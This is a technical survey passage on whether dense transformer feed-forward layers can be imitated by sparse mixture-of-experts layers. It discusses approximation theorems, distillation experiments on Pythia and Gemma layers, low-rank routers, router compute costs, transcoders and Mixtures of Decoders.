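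The limit on the number of sets is essential. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that a top-k linear router with enough constant experts, which output the same number for every input, can approximate any bounded continuous function on the unit cube. The approximation comes entirely from the router, which divides the cube into small cells. But with m experts in d dimensions, they guarantee only an error proportional to about (m/k)^(−1/d), so halving this bound requires 2ᵈ times as many experts. For d = 512, that factor has 155 digits. A theorem that sparse layers can't approximate the identity must therefore exclude such large numbers of experts.

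The size of the experts matters for the same reason. *The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025) proves that what an MoE layer can express with a given number of active parameters depends on how many different sets of experts it can activate. In the paper's example, questions cover three topics in three languages. A model that activates one expert per question needs nine experts, one for each combination, while a model that activates two needs only six, one for each topic and one for each language.

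The difference becomes enormous at the sizes used to convert dense layers. A layer with 312 experts of 32 neurons each, 4 of them active, has 128 active neurons and about 390 million possible sets of active experts. A layer with 10,000 one-neuron experts, 128 of them active, has as many active neurons and almost the same number of total neurons, but about 10²⁹⁶ possible sets. One-neuron experts may therefore be able to imitate a layer that larger experts can't. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet's theorem shows only that some MoE layers can't be matched by layers with fewer possible sets, and it assumes Gaussian or uniformly distributed inputs and experts with at least on the order of ln m neurons. It therefore doesn't prove that one-neuron experts have this advantage in imitating real layers.

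### Does the Gaussian theorem apply at realistic sizes?

The condition mᵏ ≤ e^(cd) is the same as k·ln m ≤ c·d, and Boix-Adsera doesn't give a value for c. In one of the settings he tests, d = 512, k = 128 and m = 10,000, so k·ln m is about 1,180. The theorem would apply only if c were at least 2.3.

Neither paper works out the constants, but they can be traced roughly through the proofs. The lemma from Boix-Adsera and Rigollet gives C ≈ 1.1, so c must be below 0.5. For one-neuron experts with m = 10,000, the lower bound on the error is then positive only if k is less than about d/11. The bound can therefore be positive for up to 46 active experts at d = 512 and about 370 at d = 4,096, a common size in models with around 8 billion parameters.

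Even where the bound applies, it is very weak. The same tracing gives c″ ≈ 1/90,000, so the minimum error it guarantees is at most about 0.001% of the input's variance. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet write that they did not try to optimise these constants, and the true minimum error is surely much larger. As it stands, the theorem describes what happens as d grows but gives no useful prediction for the layers in the experiments.

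Better constants would help only up to a point, because the choice of experts can carry a lot of information. In the example with 128 of 10,000 experts, there are about e⁶⁸² possible sets. Describing a d-dimensional Gaussian vector with one of eᴿ equally likely messages leaves an average squared error of at least e^(−2R/d) times its variance, by a standard limit from information theory. With R = 682 and d = 512, this is 7%. Counting sets therefore can't rule out that the choice of experts alone explains 93% of the variance of pure noise. A linear router would probably explain much less, but showing that would require an argument about how linear routers divide the space, which the proof doesn't contain.

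The theorem also covers only one kind of unstructured input. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and Gaussian vectors with the same unequal variances can be much easier to reproduce with few neurons. For these reasons, Boix-Adsera's experiment training MoE layers on Gaussian inputs is better evidence about real layer sizes than the theorem that motivated it.

### From linear maps to polynomials

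A feed-forward layer that computed only a linear map would add little to a transformer, so the positive theorem has to cover nonlinear functions too. Boix-Adsera extends it to polynomials whose terms all have the same degree p. The case p = 2 illustrates the extension.

Each output coordinate of a quadratic function is a weighted sum of products of two coordinates of x. In other words, the function uses x twice. Boix-Adsera replaces one of the two copies with the sum over active directions from the linear proof. This gives

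f(x) ≈ (v̂₁·x)M₁x + … + (v̂ₖ·x)Mₖx,

where the matrix Mᵢ describes how feature i interacts with the rest of the input. Expert i computes the i-th term. If Mᵢ has rank r, meaning that its outputs span only r dimensions, then this term requires r products of the form (v̂ᵢ·x)(u·x), with a different vector u for each product. Because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, two neurons that square their inputs can compute one product, so the expert needs 2r neurons.

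For degree p, the neurons raise their inputs to the power p, and each expert's size is r times a constant that depends on p. The error is still at most γ‖A‖, with ‖A‖ suitably defined for polynomials, because the construction replaces only one copy of x.

The new assumption is that r is small. To see what it requires, suppose the dense layer has N neurons that square their inputs, with input vectors b₁, …, b_N and output vectors a₁, …, a_N. Then

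Mᵢ = (b₁·v̂ᵢ)a₁b₁ᵀ + … + (b_N·v̂ᵢ)a_Nb_Nᵀ.

The rank of Mᵢ is at most the number of neurons that respond to feature i. If each feature affects only a few neurons, small experts are enough. But in an ordinary dense layer, almost every neuron responds at least slightly to every direction, so Mᵢ generally has rank d. The experts together would then need 2kd active neurons, far more than the dense layer has.

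For a layer with d = 1,024, 4,096 neurons and 64 active features, the construction saves neurons only if r is below 32, so the 1,024 × 1,024 matrix Mᵢ would have to be close to a matrix of rank 31 or less. Boix-Adsera doesn't test whether this is true of any trained layer. For generic polynomials, he finds that the MoE layer needs fewer active neurons than the dense layer by a factor of order d when k is constant. But a generic quadratic function requires a dense layer with on the order of d² neurons, or about a million for d = 1,024. Real dense layers have only a few times d neurons, so replacing them with an MoE layer can save far fewer.

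One of the earlier results gives some reason for optimism. Farnik and colleagues found that in trained transformers, a small change in one input feature affects few of a layer's output features. If feature i always affected the same q output features, the rank of Mᵢ would be at most q. But the affected features may differ between inputs, and then the rank could still be high.

Real layers aren't polynomials either. A SwiGLU neuron comes closest, because it multiplies two functions of x. When its gate input z is near zero, Swish(z) is about z/2, so the neuron computes roughly half the product of its two inputs. When z is large and positive, it computes almost the full product, and when z is large and negative, its output is close to zero. A quadratic function would have to scale the product by the same constant in all three cases. A polynomial of higher degree could approximate the neuron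 more closely, but the constant in the expert size grows quickly with the degree p.

### Existence and learning

The positive theorems show that suitable experts exist under certain assumptions, not that training will find them. Recent theory on mixtures of experts suggests that sparse routing reduces the computation a layer needs without making the layer easier to learn. In *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) bound the squared error of fitting an MoE model to n noisy examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to the total number of parameters divided by n, even if only a few experts are active at a time. For linear experts, they also prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Each expert is active for some inputs, so the data has to determine the weights of all of them.

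An MoE layer that copies a dense layer is trained on the dense layer's exact outputs, not noisy ones, so these rates don't carry over directly. But each expert still learns from only a fraction of the data. If 128 of 10,000 experts are active per token, the average expert receives 1.28% of the training vectors, and an expert for a rare feature receives far fewer.

A shared expert may make the task easier. He et al. show that it can learn the structure common to all inputs, so the routed experts only have to learn the local differences. Boix-Adsera's theorems don't include a shared expert.

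Finding the right experts is even harder than finding some that work. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) study a related model in which each output comes from one of the active experts plus noise. They show that a fitted model can predict well while its individual experts are wrong, because errors in experts with similar outputs can partly cancel. Their bound on the error in recovering the active experts grows like 1/Δ^(2k−2), where Δ is the smallest distance between two experts. Halving Δ multiplies the bound by 4 for k = 2 and by about 16,000 for k = 8, but has no effect for k = 1. These are upper bounds, so recovery may be easier in practice. Feed-forward MoE layers also differ from this model because they add their experts' outputs instead of choosing one, but adding outputs leaves at least as much room for errors to cancel.

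Given these limits, if an MoE layer trained to copy a dense one does so poorly, good experts may not exist, or training may have failed to find them. If it copies the dense layer well on new inputs, the approximation exists for that layer, even if the inputs are not sparse in any dictionary and the dense layer does not resemble a polynomial.

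## Training a sparse student to imitate a dense layer

Boix-Adsera tests the imitation claim by distillation, training a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher is a single feed-forward layer from a pretrained model, and the student is an MoE layer with its own weights.

### Teachers, students and data

He used the middle layers of three small models: layer 3 of Pythia-70M, layer 9 of Gemma-3-270M and layer 12 of Pythia-410M. The Pythia-70M layer has 2,048 neurons (d = 512), the Gemma layer has 2,048 gated neurons (d = 640) and the Pythia-410M layer has 4,096 neurons (d = 1,024).

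To collect inputs, he ran each model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the vectors that reached the chosen layer. He left out texts shorter than 20 tokens. This gave about 4 million vectors for training and about 200,000 from separate texts for testing.

The sparse students have m = 10,000 or 100,000 routed experts of one neuron each, with k of them active per token. A shared expert with k neurons runs on every token, so 2k neurons are active in total:

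student(x) = A·σ(Bx) + g₁(x)·σ(b₁·x)a₁ + … + gₘ(x)·σ(bₘ·x)aₘ

The first term is the shared expert, and at most k of the weights gᵢ(x) are nonzero. For comparison, Boix-Adsera also trained dense students of various widths.

Boix-Adsera trained every student to minimise squared error for 100 passes through the data, or roughly 390,000 updates, trying three learning rates for each and keeping the one with the lowest final test error. Selecting on test error makes results look slightly too good, but the effect should be small with three options and 200,000 test vectors. The dense students' error levelled off quickly and hardly depended on the learning rate, while the sparse students' error varied more. Imperfect training is therefore more likely to have raised the sparse students' error than the dense students'.

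### Fewer active neurons for the same error

In all three models, sparse students explained more of the variance than dense students with the same number of active neurons. For Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, a sparse student in some cases matched a dense one with eight times as many active neurons. Boix-Adsera doesn't claim a factor this large for Pythia-70M.

He reports exact errors for Pythia-70M in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a design to measure its effect. Every student had 256 active neurons, an eighth of the original layer's 2,048, but the split between the shared expert and the routed experts varied.

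| Shared neurons | Active routed neurons | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 2.97% |
| 64 | 192 | 2.50% |
| 128 | 128 | 2.28% |

The even split had 23% less error than the version with no shared expert. A layer with only routed experts should be able to match it, because its router could choose the same 128 neurons for every input. Boix-Adsera suggests that the shared expert makes training easier. The first row of the table shows that most of the student's accuracy doesn't depend on the shared expert.

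The errors are much lower than we would expect from the construction in his theorem. If each input combined 256 random directions in 512 dimensions, that construction would lose about three quarters of the squared length of the input to the overlaps alone. (The earlier estimate of (k − 1)/d holds only when k is much smaller than d.) Either the inputs contain far fewer than 256 features, or the trained experts have learned to correct for the overlaps.

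An earlier distillation experiment shows why some neurons may need to run all the time. *Sparse MLP Distillation*, a forum report, describes a student trained to imitate the second layer of a two-layer model, which was itself trained on simple children's stories. The student had four times as many neurons as the original layer, and a penalty on the size of the activations, rather than a router, kept most neurons off.

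About 29% of the student's neurons learned nearly the same output vector as one of the original neurons, or roughly one copy per original neuron. These copies were active much more often than the other neurons and produced most of the student's output. Even with the weakest penalty, the student's error was 3.3, compared with 1.1 for a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model. This comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, which receives the activations it has to rebuild, while the student has to compute its outputs from the layer's input.

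A stronger penalty may prevent the copies. One reader of the report trained similar students on a four-layer model and found almost no copies at the highest penalty. In Boix-Adsera's students, the shared expert could serve the same purpose as the copies, but he doesn't report whether its neurons resemble the original ones.

### Why a weaker router works better

Boix-Adsera's router is the product of two thin matrices, R = R₁R₂. R₂ reduces x to 128 numbers (256 for Pythia-410M), and R₁ uses them to score every expert. On real activations, students with these low-rank routers generally had much lower error than students with full-matrix routers. He leaves the reason open. A full matrix can represent any low-rank router, so the best full router can't be worse than the best low-rank one. He also didn't tune the rank, so better settings may exist.

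*MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) proves a limit on how many different sets of experts a low-rank router can choose. If the router is scaled so that all scores lie between −1 and 1, and the lowest score it accepts exceeds the highest it rejects by at least η, a router of rank r can choose at most (1 + 2/η)ʳ sets. There are about e⁶⁸² ways to choose 128 experts out of 10,000, so a rank-128 router could reach all of them only with gaps smaller than about 0.01. Processing real text presumably requires only a tiny fraction of these sets, which would explain why the restriction does little harm, but not why it helps.

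*L2R* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why routing in a low-dimensional space might help. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a router's scores for different experts are close together and its choices are ambiguous. Projecting the vectors into a small space spreads out the angles between them. As evidence, the paper shows that the cosines between pairs of tokens vary much more after projection to two dimensions. But the same would happen with random vectors, whose cosines have variance 1/r in r dimensions, which is 0.5 for r = 2 and about 0.0002 for r = 4,096. The method also changes how the router computes its scores, so its better results can't be attributed to the low rank alone.

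Their explanation also concerns models with far more dimensions than experts, such as 4,096 dimensions and at most 64 experts. Boix-Adsera's student models have at most 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 or more experts, and Wong and colleagues argue that the explanation doesn't apply to layers with so many experts.

The benefit also did not reappear when Wong and colleagues directly compared low-rank and full routers in small MoE transformers trained to memorise a phonebook of invented names and numbers. With everything else equal, once the rank reached 16, models with a low-rank router memorised as many entries as those with a full router, but not more.

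The gain in distillation may therefore come from how training proceeds. In a standard top-k router, an expert's row of R receives a training signal only when the router selects that expert, which is rare with so many experts. In a low-rank router, every vector helps to train R₂, which all experts share. Initial values may also matter. Wong and colleagues found that their low-rank routers worked better when the spread of the initial weights matched a standard router's. The distillation experiments provide no direct evidence for either explanation.

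On Gaussian inputs, Boix-Adsera found no significant difference between the two kinds of router. This result doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because no router gave the sparse students much advantage on those inputs.

### The Gaussian control

The sparse students store many more neurons than the dense students they outperform, so the larger network might simply do better on any data. To test this, Boix-Adsera computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the real inputs and drew the same number of random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance. One way to generate such a vector is

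x = μ + Lz,

where z contains d independent standard normal numbers and L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ. He passed these vectors through the original layer to get the target outputs, then trained sparse and dense students on them as before. This time the sparse students had no significant advantage.

The matched Gaussian preserves the variance in every direction and the correlation between every pair of coordinates. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a student can reach a low error by reproducing only the outputs that depend on those directions. It can do the same with the Gaussian vectors, so this doesn't explain why sparse students do better on real ones. The extra stored neurons don't explain it by themselves either, because the sparse students had just as many in the control.

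The Gaussian keeps only the mean and covariance of the real inputs. In the toy layer, text produced only the inputs p = (4, 1) and q = (1, 4). The matching Gaussian merges these two separate clusters into one, which is spread along the line through p and q and is densest around the midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), an input that text never produces.

Boix-Adsera attributes the results to real inputs combining a few directions from a large dictionary, but clusters could produce the same results without superposition. If the vectors for each common word lie close together, a router could assign a few experts to each word, and the student would work much like a lookup table. The advantage would then vanish on Gaussian inputs too, because they contain no clusters.

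Sparse layers are good at this kind of memorising. In a phonebook test by Wong and colleagues, models with 32 experts per layer memorised 200,000 entries, while models with 768 experts and a similar amount of computation per token memorised 1.2 million. Boix-Adsera's larger student has about 102 million weights in its experts alone, more than all of Pythia-70M. His test articles don't appear in the training data, but they use many of the same words, so outputs memorised for particular words would partly carry over to them. Comparing the error on common and rare words would show how much of the student's advantage depends on such memorising.

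A stricter control would fit a separate Gaussian to the vectors of each word, preserving the clusters but removing the finer structure within them. If the sparse students kept their advantage, the clusters would be enough to explain it. Otherwise, the explanation would have to involve differences between vectors for the same word, such as features that represent the context.

Another useful control would keep the real inputs and replace the trained layer with a random one. If sparse students could imitate the random layer equally well, their success would be evidence about the vectors that reach the layer, but little evidence about what the layer learned. Boix-Adsera's experiments show that real inputs matter, but they don't separate the contribution of the inputs from that of the trained weights.

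### Counting the router

The comparisons between sparse and dense students leave out the router, which is large relative to the original layer in Pythia-70M. That layer has 2 × 512 × 2,048 weights, or about 2.1 million. With m experts, the router has 128 × (m + 512) weights, which is 1.35 million for 10,000 experts and 12.9 million for 100,000. The table gives the same calculation for all three models, with 256 active neurons in each student. These figures are not in Boix-Adsera's paper. They are based on one multiplication per weight used and ungated neurons in the students.

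| Original layer | Weights in original layer | Weights used per token, 10,000 experts | Weights used per token, 100,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.1 million | 1.6 million (77%) | 13.1 million (626%) |
| Gemma-3-270M | 3.9 million | 1.7 million (43%) | 13.2 million (336%) |
| Pythia-410M | 8.4 million | 3.3 million (40%) | 26.4 million (315%) |

With 100,000 experts, the student needs several times as much computation as the layer it imitates, although it uses far fewer neurons. With 10,000 experts it saves computation, but the saving is much smaller than the reduction in active neurons. In Pythia-70M, a dense student with 1,570 neurons would use as much computation as the sparse student with 256 active neurons. That dense student would be over three quarters as wide as the original layer, so it would be a much harder baseline to beat.

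The eightfold advantage shrinks in the same way. In Pythia-410M, a sparse student with 10,000 experts that matches a dense student eight times as wide needs less computation only if it has more than about 200 active neurons. Below that, the router adds more computation than the sparse student saves by using fewer neurons.

A smaller router might solve this. With a rank-16 router, the Pythia-70M student with 10,000 experts would use about 0.43 million weights per token, a fifth as many as the original layer. Wong and colleagues found rank 16 sufficient in their phonebook comparison, but their models activated only 4 experts per token. A router that has to choose 128 may need a higher rank.

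PEER, a layer of one-neuron experts that Xu Owen He proposed in 2024, avoids scoring every expert by arranging them in a square grid and scoring the rows and columns separately. A million experts then require scores for only 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Wong and colleagues tested a PEER layer with 150,544 experts, 448 of them active, in a model with 512 dimensions. By their count, its routing takes about 0.23 million multiplications per token, compared with 19 million for a rank-128 router with the same number of experts.

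However, PEER was slow in practice. Wong and colleagues compared PEER, whose experts have one neuron each, with an MoE layer of the same total size that had 1,792 experts of 56 neurons each and needed about the same number of arithmetic operations. PEER took 5 times as long on a batch of 4,096 tokens and 71 times as long on a batch of 262,144. A graphics processor can multiply a large block of weights quickly, but it is slower when every token needs hundreds of neurons from different places in memory. After a short training run, the two kinds of model predicted text about equally well.

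Computation matters less to someone who wants to understand the layer, and examining 256 active neurons per token could be much easier than examining 2,048. But explaining the student would also require explaining the router, which uses more than a million weights to choose 128 of 10,000 neurons. Part of the dense layer's complexity may have moved into the router.

### From variance to predictions

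The unexplained variance of 2.28% is an average that a few tokens could dominate. Yang and colleagues note that certain token patterns in language models produce unusually large activations. Suppose 1% of tokens had outputs 20 times as long as the rest, and all outputs averaged to zero. That 1% would account for 80% of the variance. A student that reproduced those outputs perfectly could then miss 11.5% of the variance of the other 99% of tokens and still have an unexplained variance of only 2.28% overall. We don't know whether the outputs of these three layers are distributed this way, but measuring the error for each token separately would show whether they are.

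Unusually long vectors would also complicate the Gaussian control. A router could send them to their own experts, whereas a Gaussian with the same covariance spreads the variance over all tokens. Long vectors could therefore favour sparse students even without a dictionary of features.

Boix-Adsera reports no results for models with the students in place, but the reader who replied to *Sparse MLP Distillation* measured the four-layer story model's next-token loss after replacing one layer at a time with a sparse student of about 20,000 neurons. The original model's loss was 1.13. The perplexity increases below are calculated from the reader's losses.

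| Layer | Loss with the layer removed | Loss with the sparse student | Share of loss recovered | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.72 | 1.24 | 96% | 12% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 81% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 1.26 | 86% | 14% |

The share of loss recovered compares using the student with removing the layer. Layer 0 has the highest share mainly because removing it does so much damage, yet its student raises perplexity more than the students for layers 1 and 2. If the increases multiplied, replacing all four layers would raise perplexity by about 45%. The real figure could be higher, because each later student would receive inputs distorted by the earlier ones. These students had no router and copied a tiny model, so their results don't predict how Boix-Adsera's would perform. But they show that a student can look accurate by one measure and still noticeably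 worsen a model's predictions.

His choice of layers and text may also have favoured sparse students. He tested one middle layer in each model, and middle layers were among the sparsest in T5 and the most specialised in Zhao and colleagues' SwiGLU models. The inputs all came from Wikipedia, which probably contains fewer features than the full range of text the models can process, including code, conversation and other languages, so the same number of experts can cover it more easily. The hypothesis concerns all of a model's inputs, and a student trained on Wikipedia might do much worse on code.

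It is also unclear how the results would change in larger models. If the number of experts stays the same, the router takes up a smaller share of the computation as layers grow. But a larger layer may need more experts and more active neurons, as the counts of active neurons in larger T5 models suggest. Boix-Adsera's largest teacher has 4,096 neurons, while the feed-forward layers of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model have 14,336 each. Three layers from two model families are too few to establish a trend.

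### Follow-up work

As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of these experiments or published reply to them. Zhao and colleagues, who worked independently, tested regrouping rather than imitation.

The closest follow-up is *MoRE*, which Boix-Adsera co-wrote. It describes his earlier test of low-rank routers as a "limited distillation setting" and tries them in language models that have experts from the start. These routers need less computation, and Wong and colleagues used the savings to add experts. In one pair of models trained on 40 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 14.0 to 12.0 as the number of experts per layer rose from 128 to 1,536, with the same computation per token. In their largest pair, with 1,024 and 8,192 experts, perplexity fell only from 12.4 to 11.9, possibly because models of that size need more training data. The distillation experiments thus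 led to a useful MoE design, but its success doesn't show that dense layers contain hidden experts.

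## Transcoders and mixtures of decoders: other sparse replacements

Interpretability researchers were replacing feed-forward layers with sparse ones before Boix-Adsera stated his hypothesis, mainly because sparse layers are easier to understand. They don't usually call these replacements mixtures of experts, but some of them nearly are. Unlike his experiments, their tests include models with billions of parameters and measure how a replacement affects the whole model's predictions.

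### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide feed-forward layer trained to copy the output of a narrower one while keeping most of its own neurons off. Others had suggested the idea, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to study it in detail. Their transcoder computes

T(x) = A′·ReLU(B′x + b) + c

and training minimises

‖f(x) − T(x)‖² + λ·(sum of the neurons' values).

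A larger λ turns more neurons off and makes the copy less accurate. An SAE has the same form but reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder produces the layer's output from the layer's input. Each transcoder neuron is called a feature.

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Suppose feature i has value z_i and output vector a_i, and feature j in a later layer has input vector b_j. On the same token, feature i directly contributes z_i·(a_i·b_j) to the input of feature j. Only z_i depends on the text, so a_i·b_j describes the connection for any text. If the original dense layer stood between the two features, the connection would run through thousands of neurons and change with the text.

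In one test, researchers studied a feature in GPT-2 Small through its connections, without looking at the text that activated it. Its strongest connections led back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between citations, then confirmed this by reading the text.

To measure accuracy, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one layer at a time in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B and recorded the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. With the same number of active features, transcoders performed as well as or better than SAEs trained on the layer's outputs. The researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage, but the SAEs had the easier task of reconstructing their own input.

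They also judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to favour either.

A harder test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable features of a transcoder for layer 10, or only the most variable neurons of the original layer. With fewer than 24 units kept, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, though even the full transcoder did not recover all of it.

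### Adding a linear path

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, point out a limit on what transcoders can copy. While the same ReLU neurons stay active, a dense layer acts as a linear map (plus a constant). With hundreds of active neurons, this map can have a rank in the hundreds. A transcoder with 32 active features has a rank of at most 32. Paulo and colleagues therefore add a path that skips the features, a d × d matrix S that multiplies the input directly:

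T(x) = A′·topk(B′x + b) + Sx + c

They trained these skip transcoders on 8 billion tokens and compared them with SAEs and, in Pythia-160M, with plain transcoders. The loss columns show how much the model's loss rose with the replacement in place. The description score measures how well a written description predicts where a feature is active, as in Heap and colleagues' test.

| Model | Features | Active (k) | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, transcoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder | Description score, SAE | Description score, skip transcoder |
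|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 74.6 | 86.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% | 71.8 | 86.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% | 78.4 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% | 77.2 | 85.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% | 80.5 | 84.6 |

For a model with a loss of 3, a 1% increase in loss raises perplexity by about 3%, so these are fairly accurate copies of a single layer. In Pythia-160M, the linear path removed 41% of the loss added by the plain transcoder at k = 32 and 60% at k = 64, while adding only about 1% more parameters. The plain transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32, although more features should allow a closer fit, so its training may have been part of the problem.

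Skip transcoders' description scores are 4 to 15 points higher. Plain transcoders scored almost as well (85.4 in the first row), so the linear path does not cause or reduce this advantage. But SAEs for random transformers can also get high scores of this kind.

### One-neuron experts and transcoder features

A transcoder that keeps its k highest features is already a mixture of experts. Leaving out the constants, its output is the sum of

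(b_i·x)·a_i over the k features with the highest b_i·x.

An MoE layer with one-neuron experts and equal weights outputs the sum of

(1/k)·σ(b_i·x)·a_i over the k experts with the highest r_i·x,

where r_i is expert i's row in the router. If σ is ReLU and each r_i equals b_i, the two formulas agree whenever the k highest scores are positive, once every a_i in the MoE layer has been multiplied by k. The two single-neuron experts that copied the toy layer can work this way. On p = (4, 1), their values are 1 and 0.25. A transcoder with k = 1 keeps the first and outputs (7, 1), as the dense layer does.

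The MoE layer is more flexible than a transcoder, which uses one vector both to detect whether a feature is present and to measure its strength. A separate router lets the MoE layer use a different vector for each. This may help when feature directions overlap, since the vector that best avoids false positives need not be the one that best measures strength. SwiGLU neurons have a similar separation between gate and value.

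A separate selector can also take less computation. A transcoder with 10,000 features for the Pythia-70M layer would need 5.1 million multiplications to find its active features, more than twice as many as the whole layer uses. Boix-Adsera's low-rank router needs 1.35 million for 10,000 experts.

If each expert is a single neuron, saying that a layer contains hidden experts is almost the same as saying that its computation consists of sparse features. The two claims differ when experts are larger, because a router then has to switch whole groups of neurons on and off together. Results on transcoders are therefore evidence for the imitation claim at the level of single-neuron experts. They extend it to models with 2 billion parameters, with only 32 features active per token and a small loss for the whole model.

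These results don't show that a sparse copy saves computation, because the skip transcoder for Pythia-160M uses more than five times as many weights per token as the layer it replaces. The most accurate copies in the table also rely on a linear path that runs for every token.

### Mixtures of decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* that switching off individual neurons reduces accuracy too much. They propose an alternative, the Mixture of Decoders (MxD), in which each expert is a whole output matrix.

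An MxD first computes hidden units exactly as an ordinary layer does, z = σ(Bx), with as many neurons as the original layer. None of them is skipped. A gate then scores m experts from x, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights g_i(x). Each expert applies its own matrix W_i to the hidden units, and the layer adds up the results:

MxD(x) = g_1(x)·W_1z + … + g_m(x)·W_mz

Storing every W_i separately would be impossible at the scale that Oldfield and colleagues want. For 86,015 experts in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, it would take 2.16 trillion parameters. They therefore build all the experts from one shared output matrix A and give each expert only a vector c_i of d numbers:

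W_i = diag(c_i)·A

Here diag(c_i) is the matrix with c_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (Oldfield and colleagues write the same matrix transposed, as D·diag(c_n).) Multiplying by diag(c_i) rescales each output coordinate by the matching entry of c_i. Because every expert shares A, the sum simplifies to

MxD(x) = (g_1(x)·c_1 + … + g_m(x)·c_m) ⊙ (Az).

The layer computes Az once, takes the weighted sum of the k chosen vectors, and multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate. In the toy layer, Az is (7, 1) on p. If the gate gives weight ½ to each of two experts, with c = (1, 1) and c = (1, 0.5), the weighted sum is (1, 0.75) and the output is (7, 0.75).

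A short lemma shows that each expert has the same rank as A, and so keeps its capacity, if c_i has no zero entries. In that case diag(c_i) is invertible, and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank. The rank of A can be as high as d, while a transcoder's features together span only k dimensions on any token. In trained MxDs, the experts' average rank was about 99% of the maximum. The experts are still not independent of each other, because each one can only rescale the coordinates of the same vector Az.

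Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders on 480 million tokens of web text to copy layers of four models. The table gives the sizes of the MxDs. Its figures for the original layers and for the weights used per token are calculated from the layers' dimensions, with k = 32.

| Model | Experts | Weights in original layer | Weights in MxD | MxD weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
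| GPT-2 Small | 21,490 | 4.7 million | 37.7 million | 21 million |
| Pythia-410M | 28,658 | 8.4 million | 67.1 million | 38 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57,330 | 33.6 million | 268.4 million | 151 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86,015 | 75.5 million | 604 million | 340 million |

Each replacement stores eight times as many weights as the original layer and uses about 4.5 times as many for each token. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation, most of which goes into the gate that scores every expert.

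Replacing the original layer with an MxD gave the model a lower loss than replacing it with a transcoder or skip transcoder at every value of k tested. The loss with an MxD stayed about the same as k changed, while the loss with transcoders got noticeably worse with fewer active features. At the smallest k, the MxD's normalised squared error was as little as a tenth of the transcoder's. The same pattern held in other layers of the four models.

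Oldfield and colleagues also had GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M continue 512 texts from their first four words. The continuations matched the original model's for longer with an MxD than with the other replacements.

One test of whether the experts in a mixture of decoders (MxD) are specialised is to look for single experts whose gate scores predict a known property of a text, such as its topic, language or sentiment. On 24 such tasks, the best MxD expert did about as well as the best transcoder feature. On 10 tasks about people named in a text, such as their occupation, MxDs did slightly worse on average. These scores are for the best of tens of thousands of experts, so they don't show how specialised a typical expert is.

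In a steering test, the researchers strengthened one expert at a time and had the model continue the words "Let's talk about". Two language models rated how strongly the continuations shared a theme and how fluent they were. MxDs again did about as well as transcoders.

### Why a mixture of decoders is so accurate

An MxD can be accurate even if the original layer isn't sparse, because it includes a complete dense layer of the original width. If every c_i were all ones and the gate's weights always added up to 1, the MxD could reproduce the original layer exactly, whatever that layer computes. This is the trivial case of a shared expert as wide as the layer. A low error at a small k is therefore weak evidence about whether the original layer contains hidden experts.

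Several of Oldfield and colleagues' results suggest that most of the approximation's accuracy comes from its dense part. That would explain their finding that the loss depends little on k. The form of the hidden units also matters. For Llama-3.2-3B, hidden units with the original layer's SwiGLU design gave an error almost ten times smaller than ungated ones.

A different mixture, whose experts have low rank but whose hidden units all stay active, was less accurate than an MxD but still far more accurate than transcoders. High-rank experts therefore explain only part of the MxD's advantage over transcoders.

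All of these comparisons are with other sparse layers. Training a dense student of the original width in the same way would show how much the experts add. Until someone makes that comparison, MxDs are better evidence that a dense layer can support tens of thousands of interpretable switches than that it was already sparse.

### The part that is always on

Boix-Adsera's student model, the skip transcoder and the MxD all combine a part that runs for every token with a part that depends on the input. The table compares one example of each, with shares calculated from the layers' dimensions.

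| Replacement | Always-on part | Its size relative to the original layer | Chosen for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adsera's student for Pythia-70M | Shared expert of 128 neurons | 6% | 128 of at least 10,000 neurons |
| Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoder for Pythia-160M | Linear map from input to output | 12.5% | 32 of 32,768 features |
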